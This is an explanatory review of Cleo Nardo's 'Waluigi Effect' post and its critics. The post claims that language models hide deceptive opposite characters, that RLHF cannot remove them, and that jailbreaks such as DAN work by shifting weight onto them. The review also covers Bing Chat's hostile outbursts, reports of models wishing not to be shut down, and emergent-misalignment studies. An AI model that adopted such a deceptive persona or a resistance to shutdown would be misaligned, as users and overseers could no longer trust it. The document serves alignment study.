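# The Waluigi Effect: reception and criticism of Cleo Nardo's post

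## What the Waluigi post claimed and how LessWrong first received it

The Waluigi Effect is the supposed tendency of a large language model (LLM) to show a bad trait more readily after being trained to have the opposite, good one. LLMs are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can then write or converse. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) is the best-known statement of the idea. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members have long worried about advanced AI. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where the hero Luigi has a villainous counterpart, Waluigi. Know Your Meme traces its use on Twitter to 20 February 2023. Nardo calls the character one wants from the model a luigi, and a character with the opposite trait, who may pretend to be the luigi, a waluigi.

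### Bing Chat and the first jailbreaks

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, which many users knew as Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft (2023) later explained that the chatbot ran partly on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March. More than a million people tried the chatbot in the first two weeks. Microsoft said most of them responded well, but Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes...* (2023) reported that others received insults, professions of love and other bizarre language.

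The exchange that Nardo later singled out began with a question about where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022. When the user cited the date on a phone, the chatbot suggested that the phone was faulty and, as Vice reported, added a smiley face. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, collected screenshots of this and similar conversations in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), which includes the line "My rules are more important than not harming you". Hubinger was surprised at how bad the chatbot's fine-tuning (its training after the first stage) appeared to be. GeekWire reported that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose lost sleep over a conversation with the chatbot.

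Microsoft offered a simpler alternative to Nardo's explanation from the start. *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) reported that problems tended to occur in sessions of 15 or more questions. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Neither cause involves a hidden second character, since a chatbot that copies its user's tone will become hostile with a hostile user regardless of its training. Microsoft then cut the length of conversations.

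Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot, were meanwhile finding "jailbreaks", messages that got it to break OpenAI's rules. The best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), produced a brash, rebellious character who would readily do much of what OpenAI had forbidden.

### Base models, RLHF and simulators

An LLM starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how developers turn a base model into an assistant. Predicting text well requires some model of the people in it. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants, the LLM has to represent what each of them knows and wants. A developer can therefore make a rough assistant from a base model by giving it the opening of a dialogue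 between a user and a helpful assistant and letting it write the assistant's next line.

Further training improves those lines. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people score the LLM's answers, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the LLM learns to produce answers with high predicted scores.

Nardo's account of the result rests on simulator theory, the view that an LLM imitates the many processes and characters that could have produced the text so far. Marks and colleagues credit the pseudonymous writer janus, among others, with an early version from 2022. Nardo's half-formal statement counts every source of text on the internet as a process, including a chess game between Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. A model that has learned from such games can also continue a game that never took place, such as one between Carlsen and Queen Elizabeth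 II. The Carlsen and Elizabeth in that game are simulacra, characters that the model is imitating.

Before any prompt arrives, the model gives each process a starting weight, which depends on its training data, its architecture and its training algorithm. The prompt then changes the weights roughly as Bayes's rule would:

*new weight of a process ∝ starting weight × probability that this process would have produced the prompt*

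The prediction for the next token is the weighted average of what all the processes would write. Nardo calls this mixture a superposition, a term from quantum physics.

On this view, a description in a prompt is evidence about what kind of text the prompt is, and the model need not treat the description as true. Nardo illustrates this with flattery. If a prompt introduces Alice as smart and honest, the answers improve, because characters described that way on the internet tend to give better answers. If it introduces Jane as having an IQ of 9,000, the answers should get worse. Nobody has such an IQ, so the text is probably fiction, and geniuses in bad fiction often make mistakes when the plot requires it. Adding a sentence that says the story is true does not help, since a storyteller could have written that sentence too.

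The idea that the assistant is a character the model simulates has lasted. Writing for Anthropic three years later, Marks and colleagues still use it and report that they have found it useful for years, though they are unsure how complete an account it gives. Accepting this idea does not require accepting the post's claims about waluigis.

### The four claims

Nardo makes four claims, and readers accepted some and rejected others. The elicitation claim, which defines the effect, is that after a chatbot is trained to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to elicit the exact opposite. The complexity argument is meant to explain why. The attractor conjecture is about what happens in long conversations, and the RLHF claim is about whether the standard remedy can work. The elicitation claim could be true even if the other three were false.

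To illustrate it, Nardo imagines someone who wants a chatbot that dislikes croissants and writes a short dialogue as a prompt. Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees and adds "Boo France". Alice tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and Bob declares a full English breakfast the only one for a patriot. If these lines opened a novel, a reader might well suspect that Bob lives under a dictatorship that controls what people eat for breakfast, that he is saying what the police want to hear, and that he will be leading the uprising by the last chapter. He might also be a sincere croissant-hater in a romantic comedy. The text so far fits both characters, so the model mixes a luigi who dislikes croissants with a waluigi who secretly loves them. If the waluigi had a fifth of the weight and would praise croissants in half of his replies, the model would praise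 them in about one reply in ten. Nardo adds that this waluigi is more a rebel than a villain.

The definition refers to training, but the example uses only a prompt. Nardo treats both as ways of applying "optimisation pressure" toward a character. That is a substantial assumption, because only training changes the network.

Nardo gives three explanations of the effect and regards them as versions of the same one. The first is that rules tend to appear where people break them. Someone who sees a forum rule against discussing pink elephants will expect to find users discussing them, and someone who learns that a country has a law against motorbike gangs will expect it to have such gangs. An LLM trained on such text should learn this pattern and apply it to rules that weren't in its training data. This explanation doesn't depend on fiction, so it is harder to dismiss as a quirk of novels in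 the training data.

The complexity argument is the most technical of the three. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength, and gives ChatGPT a profile that includes polite (+0.8), racist (−0.7) and deceitful (−0.2). Politeness and racism are intricate concepts, and it takes a great deal of information to specify them. The number beside each takes very little, perhaps a single bit. Nardo measures this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. In symbols, with K for that length:

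*K(waluigi, given luigi) is much smaller than K(waluigi)*

Suppose that a full description of the luigi takes 10,000 bits and covers 100 traits. Someone who already has that description can specify a character with one trait reversed by naming the trait, which takes about seven more bits. So once a developer has found the luigi, finding its opposite takes little more work. Nardo doubted that Kolmogorov complexity was quite the right measure for LLMs and preferred a "semiotic" complexity based on the model's starting weights, but had not yet worked out how the two are connected. Critics in the comments soon questioned the inference that a character with a short description is a likely one.

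The third explanation comes from storytelling. Plots pair heroes with their opposites, so a reader who has met the hero can often guess the villain. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita are kind, love dogs and want a family, while Cruella de Vil is cruel, hates dogs and wants fur. But Cruella is a separate person, whereas the croissant example depends on Bob himself being a fraud. Learning to predict a villain somewhere in the story is not enough for a model to predict that the helpful assistant is the villain. It must also learn the narrower pattern of a trusted character who turns out to have been lying, which the first explanation accounts for better than the third.

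The attractor conjecture, which Nardo labels tentative, is that a long conversation ends in the waluigi and stays there. Some lines, such as a confession of love for croissants, are natural for a waluigi and nearly impossible for a luigi. One such line drives the luigi's weight to almost nothing, and Nardo thinks it never recovers. No line can rule out the waluigi in the same way, because a waluigi who is pretending will say whatever a luigi would say. Each new token therefore carries some risk of a change that the model cannot undo, and over enough tokens the change will happen. Commenters quickly disputed the arithmetic.

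As evidence, Nardo cites Hubinger's list, in which the chatbot turns rude and never turns polite again. Nardo sums up the asymmetry: "Polite people are always polite; rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite." The list is weak evidence because Hubinger was collecting examples of bad behaviour, so a conversation that briefly went wrong and then recovered was less likely to be included.

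The last claim, which has the largest practical stakes, is that RLHF cannot remove deceptive waluigis and may make matters worse. Nardo argues that a deceptive waluigi gives the approved answer whenever it is being watched, which is always the case during RLHF, so it earns the same reward as the luigi and survives alongside it. Nardo also cites two outside findings, neither of which compares a trained trait with its opposite. Ethan Perez and colleagues had found that models expressed, among other things, a wish not to be shut down, and that most of the tendencies they measured increased with model size and the amount of RLHF. janus had preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a model more likely to fall into states it does not leave, though Nardo was unsure how closely this resembled the Waluigi Effect.

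Nardo explains jailbreaks in the same way. Nardo thinks the badly behaved character is in the mixture from the start, and the user's messages shift all the weight onto it. Most people imagine instead that the user tricks a well-behaved character into behaving badly. The day before the post appeared, Nardo tested a jailbreak written on this principle and counted its success as good evidence for simulator theory. A single success is some evidence, but without a comparison to other methods, it cannot show that the theory explains why the jailbreak worked.

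The conclusion is stronger than the word "tentative" suggests. If the theory is right, Nardo writes, RLHF is "an irreparably inadequate solution to the AI alignment problem" and probably makes a catastrophe more likely. Nardo had also come to take more seriously the science-fiction plots that alignment researchers usually dismiss, as well as s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

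### The first readers

Nardo published the post on 3 March 2023 (UTC). Hubinger moved it to the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work on alignment. By September 2025 it had 188 comments and a score of 638 from readers' votes, according to *Waluigi Effect* (2023), LessWrong's reference page for the term. The next-highest-scoring post on that page, also by Nardo, had 145.

Much of the early response was positive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the post great but wanted a version for people with essentially no technical knowledge. He thought it was already more accessible to them than most posts, but not accessible enough. Another reader wondered whether Nardo's repeated references to "GPT-4", which had not yet been publicly released, were a mistake or a narrative device.

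The commenter MadHatter also praised the post and strongly upvoted it, but wished someone could turn its more evocative mathematical phrases into a mechanistic theory with precise, testable predictions. MadHatter's example was the phrase about waluigi "eigen-simulacra" as attractor states. Nardo replied that readers should take the mathematical terms loosely. In another thread, Nardo conceded that "attractor" might be the wrong technical word and asked for the right term for a weight that can jump to 100% in a single token and stay there.

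The user skybrian wanted to drop the physics language altogether. Skybrian argued that the chat transcript is the only state the system has, so there is no mathematical model of a world behind it, and that "story" and "story-generator" describe the situation better than "simulation". Stories often contain reversals, and a character who loudly hates something may change his mind, as in the children's book *Green Eggs and Ham*. In skybrian's view, one can point this out without mentioning superposition.

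The user "the gears to ascension" largely agreed but thought that "superposition" points at something important. The user argued that anyone who can add to a story can change it drastically, and that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to write one that withstands a hostile co-author, just as anyone can ruin a great novel with unauthorised fan fiction.

For the croissant example, skybrian's vocabulary works as well as Nardo's and is easier to follow. But the attractor conjecture describes how the balance between two readings shifts from line to line, and describing that shift requires weights, whatever the mixture is called.

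Nardo raised a problem with the weights while answering a question about a diagram in the post. The same LLM can be split into simulacra in more than one way, which threatens to leave simulator theory "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". For example, an equal mix of an always-polite character and an always-rude one yields exactly the same conversations as a single character who tosses a coin at the outset and stays polite or rude accordingly. A waluigi holds half the weight in the first description, but there is no waluigi in the second. Nardo compared this to the preferred basis problem in quantum mechanics, where physicists face a similar choice among ways of splitting up one state, and promised a separate paper on possible solutions. Without a solution, a waluigi's weight has no definite value to measure, and the predictions that MadHatter asked for are hard to state.

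## Objections to the complexity argument and to the attractor conjecture

Most critics in the comments set that problem aside and, like Nardo, treated a waluigi's weight as having a definite value. They asked whether the complexity argument gives any reason to expect a large weight, and whether the weight has to grow as a conversation goes on.

### What it costs to specify an opposite

The complexity argument has two steps. The first is that K(waluigi, given luigi) is far below K(waluigi), because reversing the signs of luigi's traits adds little to the description. The second, which gets little attention in the post, is that a character with a short description is easy to elicit from an LLM.

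Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disputed the first step because the length of a description depends on the coding scheme, the language it is written in. Nardo's scheme lists traits and puts a number beside each, so by construction the signs add little length. Pope counted tokens instead. "Captain Picard", the upright starship captain of *Star Trek*, becomes "Evil Captain Picard" with one extra word, but the description is so short that the sign makes up a third or a fifth of the total. Another of Pope's examples, which involves the Romulans, a hostile power in the series, is 17 tokens long. If reversing a character requires a backstory, the reversal can take more tokens than the name.

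Switching from one programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object. This is the standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity against this kind of objection, but the fixed amount can easily exceed the few bits that a sign is supposed to add. Pope's token counts also have a weakness, because an LLM may assign a higher probability to a long phrase than to a short one. They show that the choice of code matters, but not which code an LLM's weights follow.

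The commenter Vitor thought Kolmogorov complexity was "basically a fake framework" here. There are many notions of complexity, and nothing in the argument needs this one. Nardo's answer was semiotic complexity, which the post defines as

*S(X) = −log₂ P(X)*

where P(X) is the starting weight that the LLM gives to character X. A character with a weight of 1/8 has a complexity of 3 bits, and one with a weight of 1/1,024 has a complexity of 10. This answers Pope, because the code is now the LLM's own. But it also takes most of the force out of the argument. A short description was supposed to be a reason for expecting the waluigi to be likely. Under the new definition "simple" just means "likely", so someone who says that the waluigi is simple once the luigi is in place has only restated the claim.

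The new measure also undermines the inequality for familiar traits. Rudeness is an intricate concept, but rude people are common in the internet text an LLM is trained on. If one forum user in 64 is rude, specifying a rude user from scratch takes 6 bits. Picking out one trait among 100 and reversing it takes about 7, so starting from a polite character doesn't shorten the description. The argument is stronger for elaborate characters that hardly ever occur in the training data.

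For the second step, suppose that the reversal takes 3 bits, enough to pick one trait out of eight, and that a character's weight halves with every extra bit. The waluigi is then only 1/8 as likely as the luigi. With the 7 bits of the 100-trait character, the ratio is about 1/128. These ratios don't show whether the waluigi is more likely than it was before training, which is the elicitation claim.

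A luigi might start with 0.8% of the weight and its waluigi with 0.1%. If training multiplies both by 100, they end at 80% and 10%, and the waluigi has become far easier to elicit. But if training raises only the luigi, to 80%, the waluigi is no easier to elicit than before. The characters' initial relative complexity is the same in both cases, so the elicitation claim follows only if training raises both weights together.

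There is some reason to expect that favouring the luigi might also strengthen the waluigi. One commenter observed that favouring characters who look helpful mostly yields helpful characters, but also adds weight to any harmful ones that look harmless much of the time. By Bayes's rule, a prompt that makes the luigi more likely also makes a waluigi who would write exactly the same text more likely, by the same factor. Training changes the network itself, and only experiments can settle how far it strengthens both characters together. In either case, the reason is that the waluigi outwardly resembles the luigi, and this reason doesn't depend on how many bits it takes to describe them.

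The argument also implies, though the post does not dwell on it, that the waluigi that takes the fewest extra bits to specify differs from the luigi in a single trait. Under Nardo's scheme, specifying which ten of 100 traits to reverse would take about 44 bits. An instruction to reverse everything would be short, but it would reverse the character's intelligence along with its manners. Another commenter argued that DAN differed from ChatGPT in this limited way, being less filtered but still friendly, informative and not at all homicidal. The commenter was not wholly reassured, because the one reversed trait might be the one that people most need the AI to have.

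### Whether the switch has to come

Under the attractor conjecture, the switch is certain because every token carries some risk of it. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, replied that this reasoning assumes its conclusion. The switch would be certain if the luigi's starting weight were zero, but if there is any chance that the character really is a luigi, each token without a betrayal is slight evidence that no betrayal is coming.

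Vivek Hebbar supplied a toy case. A luigi always says A. A waluigi says A or B with equal chance, and the two start with equal weight. Each A is twice as likely to come from the luigi as from the waluigi, so it doubles the odds in the luigi's favour. After *n* A's in a row, the waluigi's probability is

*1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)*

and the chance that the next letter is a B is half of that.

| A's so far | Waluigi's probability | Chance that the next letter is B | Share of all runs still without a B |
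|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 75% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 56.3% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 | 50.05% |

The last column approaches 50% and never goes below it, so half of all runs never produce a B. A repeated risk makes an event certain only if the risk doesn't shrink too fast. A steady risk of 1% per letter would eventually make a B certain, but here the risk roughly halves with each letter.

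Chris van Merwijk illustrated the objection with two programs, one that prints random bits and one that prints only zeros. A single 1 permanently rules out the second program, but no finite run of zeros completely rules out the first. If a perfect Bayesian predictor starts by giving the programs equal weight and generates its own text, it will print zeros forever in half of its runs, whereas the post's reasoning implies that it should always end up with the random program. Van Merwijk concluded that Nardo's argument would fail for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every possible program and favours short ones.

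Nardo conceded that the original argument had been "sloppy". Seventeen days after the post, Nardo (2023) tried to treat the subject more rigorously in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, and accepted there that the expected change in each weight is exactly zero when the context window is unlimited. In Hebbar's example, the first letter raises the waluigi's weight from 1/2 to 1 with probability 1/4 and lowers it to 1/3 with probability 3/4, so the expected weight is still 1/2. The weight can rise or fall in an individual conversation, but on average it does not drift toward the waluigi.

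Nardo did notice a real asymmetry, however. The original post linked it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence that text from one source provides against another. In Hebbar's case, each letter from the luigi provides one bit of evidence against the waluigi, whereas a single B is conclusive against the luigi. The luigi therefore gains weight gradually and loses it all at once. This sudden loss makes the switch look dramatic but does not make it happen more often.

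### The rescue by the context window

Abram Demski and Tom Shlomi showed how the conjecture could still hold. Gao's reasoning works for a perfect predictor, but an LLM can use only a limited stretch of recent text, its context window. Shlomi imagined a window of ten letters and a waluigi that says only B after its first B. However long the run of A's, only the last ten fit in the window, so the waluigi's probability never falls below 1/1,025. A B is therefore sure to appear eventually. From then on the luigi's probability is zero, and the LLM keeps simulating the waluigi.

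"Eventually" can be a long time. When the window holds ten A's, the chance of a B is 1/2,050 per letter, so the average wait is 2,050 letters, or about 20 seconds at 100 letters a second. At the same speed, the average wait is about 2.1 million letters (six hours) with a window of 20 letters, and more than two quadrillion (700,000 years) with a window of 50. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the size of GPT-3's, the average wait in tokens is a 617-digit number.

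These figures make the critics' case look somewhat stronger than it is, because Hebbar's waluigi gives himself away half the time. If he slips only once in 1,000 tokens, a window of 2,048 tokens without a slip is fairly weak evidence of sincerity and leaves him with about 11% of the weight. The average wait for him to appear drops to around 8,800 tokens, which a long conversation could reach. With a window of 32,768 tokens, the context window of the larger version of GPT-4, the same waluigi would take more than 10¹⁷ tokens to appear. This reply to the critics therefore works best for waluigis who slip roughly once per window or less often.

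The trap also depends on Shlomi's change to the waluigi. In Hebbar's version, the waluigi keeps choosing between A and B at random after his first B. Eventually he says A ten times in a row, the last B drops out of the window, and the LLM is again almost certain that it is dealing with a luigi. This takes 2,046 letters on average, almost exactly as long as the wait for the first B. Over a long run the window is free of B's about half the time, so there is no trap. With a limited window, the LLM loses evidence against the luigi as well as evidence for him, so the waluigi is a trap only if he keeps producing new evidence against the luigi.

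Nardo's follow-up, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, builds this condition into a toy model. The model has a friendly token F, an unfriendly token U and a blank that pads out short prompts. The luigi prints F. The waluigi prints U if the window already contains a U. Otherwise he usually prints F to keep up the pretence, but sometimes reveals himself by printing U. The LLM weighs the luigi and waluigi hypotheses by Bayes's rule, adds a token to the end of the window and deletes the first. In the long run the window fills with U's, whatever it held at first.

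Tomek Korbak called the toy model implausible. An LLM's last step, the softmax function, turns its scores into probabilities and never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so a waluigi can always switch back. Nardo replied that states with no exit do exist at temperature zero, where the LLM always picks the most likely token. But temperature zero also keeps the LLM from entering those states. In Hebbar's case, B is never the most likely letter while only A's have appeared, so the LLM would say A forever. At any higher temperature, a finite context window and a softmax guarantee that every switch eventually happens, including the switch back to the luigi. The important question is how much time the LLM spends in each state, and the toy model assumes an answer.

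Other readers of the follow-up doubted that the deletion of old tokens mattered in practice. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, expected nearly all interesting behaviour to occur within GPT-4's 32,000 tokens. Nardo was "tempted to defer" but was still convinced that people would find ways to fill any window. The user LeBleu pointed out that OpenAI's programming interface returned an error when a prompt was too long instead of deleting tokens, so developers had to decide what to cut. A popular software library had the LLM summarise the oldest messages and kept the summary. Roger Dearnaley replied to Nanda that even models with very long windows recall the middle of a text less well than its ends, which is a different effect with a similar result.

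Robert_AIZI's objection includes a practical remedy. It adds to Nardo's toy model a token L that makes the LLM behave as the luigi whenever L is in the context window. If the system deletes the oldest token whenever the window is full, L eventually drops out and the waluigi takes over. If it keeps the first token and deletes the second, L followed by any number of F's is stable. Robert_AIZI assumed that ChatGPT protected its hidden instructions this way, because otherwise the people behind DAN would have discovered that they could break its rules by overfilling the window.

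Nardo accepted in the comments on the original post that switches to a waluigi "aren't inevitable", and described this as a "more pedantic and less dramatic" version of the claim. The remaining claim was that a limited context window favours characters who can reveal themselves in a few words, which a waluigi can do more easily than a luigi. One reader agreed but remembered waluigis turning up sooner than the size of GPT-3's window would suggest. Nardo replied, correctly, that a waluigi can still appear early. In Hebbar's case, for example, half of the runs that ever contain a B start with one. But a perfect predictor with unlimited memory would produce the same early switches, so they are evidence that the waluigi had a good deal of weight at the start and don't support the idea that conversations drift toward him.

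### Chatbots and villains that turn back

The conjecture also predicts that a character who has turned bad stays bad. Aaron Scher tried the jailbreak from Nardo's post, which features a rebellious character called Chad McCool. ChatGPT gave one harmful answer, but went back to being a well-behaved assistant when Scher asked for more. Scher hadn't tested this rigorously, and found the evidence from the Bing conversations mixed. Pope had also seen chatbots return to normal.

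Another commenter asked why Scher attributed the second reply to a luigi rather than to a waluigi who had gone back to pretending. Scher had no very strong reasons. But the question is a bigger problem for the conjecture than for Scher's observation. If a polite answer after a rude one still counts as the waluigi's, no conversation could be evidence against the claim that the waluigi stays. The original evidence from Bing would also lose its value, because a return to politeness would have proved nothing.

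Pope also noted that most of the attractors people actually find in LLMs are endless repetition. Nardo came to agree. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* says that waluigis are neither the only attractors nor the most likely ones, and gives the example of an LLM that writes "the dog and the dog and the dog" without end. The loop persists because, once the phrase fills the context window, each new word leaves the LLM with practically the same text to continue. A conversation with a hostile character is much less stable, because the user keeps adding new text.

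Zachary Witten and Seb Farquhar also objected to the post's appeal to storytelling, pointing out that stories have villains who are redeemed as well as heroes who are unmasked. Examples in the comments include Captain Renault, the cynical police chief in *Casablanca* who sides with the hero at the end, and Scrooge, who becomes generous after three ghosts visit him. The comments also include an untested suggestion to win back the hostile Bing chatbot by congratulating it on having fooled its creators into thinking that it disliked people, and then carrying on as friends.

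Nardo granted that some weight remains on luigis who are only pretending to have gone bad, but guessed that it was small. Nardo added that such a double agent would still be deceptive and give out forbidden information. The second point is stronger, since a user who wants instructions for hot-wiring a car doesn't care why the character supplies them. But it concerns the harm a bad character can do while present, not whether that character ever leaves, which was the subject of the conjecture.

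The redeemed villain also exposes a gap in the reasoning. The mathematics favors whichever character is pretending, whether that character is secretly good or evil. If a story begins with a brute who may secretly be kind, the same argument makes kindness the attractor. Several commenters therefore proposed training a chatbot to be bad, then prompting it with a line that reveals it is good at heart. One of them noted that the experiment would help show whether waluigis are attractors at all.

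## Whether training a trait makes its opposite easier to elicit: the missing tests and later evidence

To test whether training an LLM for a good trait makes the opposite easier to elicit, one would compare how much effort it takes to bring out the opposite in the same LLM before and after the training. Nardo's post doesn't include this comparison. Its main evidence is that one trained chatbot, Bing's, behaved badly. Training a chatbot to be bad and then coaxing it back would test a different claim, the attractor conjecture.

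Pope's simpler explanation for that evidence was that training had made bad behaviour rarer and therefore more noticeable. Suppose that a base model is rude in one conversation in ten and a trained chatbot in one in 1,000. People don't post screenshots of the base model being rude, because they don't expect it to be polite. But if a million people each have one conversation with the chatbot, 1,000 of them will have a rude reply to post, so the chatbot gets the worse reputation even though it is rude 100 times less often.

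This doesn't refute the elicitation claim, because a trait can become rarer in ordinary use and still become easier to bring out on purpose. But screenshots alone can't support the claim. Arthur Conmy, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, also complained that the evidence came mostly from Bing Chat and that Nardo had not separated the effects of training from those of increased capability. A more capable LLM can play any character better, including a hostile one. Bing's chatbot ran partly on GPT-4, so it differed from earlier chatbots in ability as well as in training.

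### How RLHF could strengthen a character that never appears

The user cfoster0 asked how RLHF would strengthen a waluigi that never appears in training. RLHF rewards answers, so an inclination to betray users that never affects an answer is not itself rewarded.

Nardo replied by describing the LLM as a population of simulacra. In this view, RLHF works like selective breeding and increases the weight of both the luigi and a waluigi pretending to be one.

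An LLM doesn't store its characters separately, so training may not strengthen or weaken each one as a whole. The picture assumes that it does, and much of cfoster0's question was about that assumption. If the luigi and the waluigi use the same parts of the network to write a polite answer, rewarding politeness strengthens those parts and makes both characters better at being polite. It doesn't necessarily strengthen whatever would make the waluigi stop being polite.

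Pope argued that RLHF penalises waluigis in proportion to how often they defect. Suppose each defection during training halves a character's weight and an approved answer leaves it unchanged. Over 2,000 scored answers, a waluigi that defects once in 100 answers would defect about 20 times, cutting its weight about a million-fold. One that defects once in 10,000 answers would probably never defect during training, so its weight wouldn't change. The waluigis that keep their weight are therefore those that hardly ever defect, and they will hardly ever defect in similar conversations after training either.

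The exception is a waluigi who defects only in situations that never come up in training. RLHF never penalises this character, so Pope's objection doesn't refute the weaker half of the RLHF claim, that RLHF can't be relied on to remove every deceptive waluigi. The stronger half, that RLHF makes matters worse, needs separate evidence.

Readers disputed both outside findings that Nardo offered as such evidence. Perez and colleagues had measured a wish not to be shut down, which isn't the opposite of helpfulness. An assistant might express that wish because it can't help anyone once it is off. janus's observations about models getting stuck came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not trained with RLHF, so they could not show what RLHF does.

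### The demand for tests

Jeff Kaufman proposed comparing RLHF-trained models with raw ones. Conmy wanted the theory's supporters to register predictions in advance and run blind tests. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote a transcript would find it harder to count a polite reply as a waluigi pretending.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, which builds and releases open models, pointed out under the username StellaAthena that outsiders lacked access to the models they would need to test this. Meta removed part of this obstacle in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat model trained with RLHF.

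A tester who has both the base model and the trained chatbot must still decide what counts as effort. A base model will readily continue a dialogue in which the assistant is rude. A trained chatbot may need a long jailbreak first, after which a few words might be enough to specify the character. The elicitation claim looks false for rudeness if the jailbreak counts as effort, but it may be true if only the last few words count. Nardo does not specify in the definition whether the jailbreak counts.

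The tester must also choose which opposite to test for. The opposite of a helpful assistant might be one that refuses every request, or one that accepts them all and sabotages the work, and a result for one is only weak evidence about the other.

### The forum experiments of 2023

Robert_AIZI, who had suggested protecting the first token in the context window, ran some tests that spring on a related question, whether an LLM shown false statements goes on to produce more of them.

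In *Early results*, Robert_AIZI gave GPT-4 up to 1,024 false sums, such as "6+3=10", followed by an unfinished one, and ran 100 prompts at each length. Wrong answers became more common as the number of false sums rose to 32, less common up to 128, and more common again up to 1,024, but never exceeded 38 in 100. Ten times, GPT-4 began a comment, such as "This sequence does not follow", instead of giving a number.

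A perfect Bayesian predictor would have started predicting false sums much sooner. If it starts with odds of a million to one against a writer who gets every sum wrong, and an ordinary writer gets one sum in 1,000 wrong, each false sum multiplies the odds in favour of the bad writer by 1,000. The odds are even after two false sums and 1,000 to one in favour of the bad writer after three. Robert_AIZI called the evidence for simulator theory mixed. But all the false sums were in the user's message, and GPT-4 was replying as an assistant who had not yet said anything false.

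For the next study, Robert_AIZI published the hypotheses, prompts and analysis plan in *Pre-registering a study* on 7 April 2023, before collecting the data. A version of GPT-3.5 had to answer questions by choosing between two words, such as whether apples are red or blue. The conversation already contained zero to ten wrong answers, presented as the model's own. Ten versions of the instructions produced 10,650 responses, of which 12 were in an unusable format.

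At first the effect looked small. The original *Research Report* gave the example of accuracy falling from 100% to 86%. Robert_AIZI then found a bug that had labelled the earlier wrong answers as system messages, which normally carry a developer's instructions, instead of as the assistant's replies. *I was wrong, simulator theory is real* reports that correcting the labels changed the result completely.

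| Instruction added to the prompt | Wrong answers at the start | How the rate changed | After ten earlier wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer incorrectly | over 90% | stayed high | over 90% |
| Be as correct as your previous answers | about 0% | about 90% after four | over 90% |
| Choose to be a "Luigi" (always right) or a "Waluigi" (always wrong) | about 0% | about 90% after two | over 90% |
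| The other seven versions | about 0% | still about 0% after two | about 60% |

The bug showed that the same false answers had little effect under one label and a large effect under another, so GPT-3.5 was responding to what the assistant had said and not just to false text in its context window. That fits the idea of a character, but Robert_AIZI added that it also fits several explanations that don't involve simulator theory, and agreed with a commenter that the title was an overclaim.

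The figures fit the attractor conjecture less well. Nardo had written that a single line of dialogue could trigger the change, but under seven of the ten instructions, a single wrong answer made almost no difference. According to the corrected *Research Report*, it took at least three wrong answers to bring the rate above 10%, and each additional wrong answer then raised it by about seven percentage points. GPT-3.5 switched quickly under the Luigi and Waluigi instruction, but that instruction had already supplied both characters and explained how to tell them apart.

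The study also tested Nardo's idea that extravagant flattery backfires. Four of the instructions said the AI had an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000. If Nardo was right, earlier mistakes should have carried over more strongly at the higher values. Robert_AIZI found no statistically significant difference.

The study does not test the elicitation claim, because it had no untrained model for comparison. A commenter suggested repeating it with code-davinci-002, the base model behind GPT-3.5, which was still available through Microsoft. Robert_AIZI had also written all the wrong answers. A planned extension would instead leave the model's own answers in the conversation, which could show whether it ever starts giving wrong answers unprompted and then continues to do so.

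### When bad training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned LLMs to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave misaligned answers to many prompts unrelated to code, a finding now called emergent misalignment. After training on 6,000 such examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

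The control suggests that the model was learning something about the assistant's character. Someone who hides security holes in a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a class is being helpful. Marks and colleagues explain the finding similarly, treating the training examples as evidence that shifts the LLM toward a different persona.

Emergent misalignment, which is easy to mistake for the Waluigi Effect, comes from training on bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in other ways too. Nardo claims instead that training on *good* behaviour makes bad behaviour easier to elicit. The finding would support Nardo's claim if training on the same insecure code corrupted a well-trained assistant more easily than the base model it came from.

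Researchers at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the network and, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text, and that turning it up or down amplifies or suppresses the misalignment. This is good evidence for one part of Nardo's picture, that an LLM learns bad characters from its training text and later training can bring them out.

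The OpenAI researchers also tried to realign a misaligned model. By their main measure, 35 steps of training on secure code were enough, although some other measures took much longer to recover. When they instead used health data to realign a model trained on insecure code, the toxic persona's activity fell but did not return to its original level. So good training can restore good behaviour while leaving a trace of the bad character, as the weaker half of the RLHF claim would suggest. If the elicitation claim were right, though, good training should make the bad character easier to bring out, and the fall in activity suggests it became harder. Activity is only a rough guide to how easily a user could bring the character out, so the result is evidence against the claim but not conclusive.

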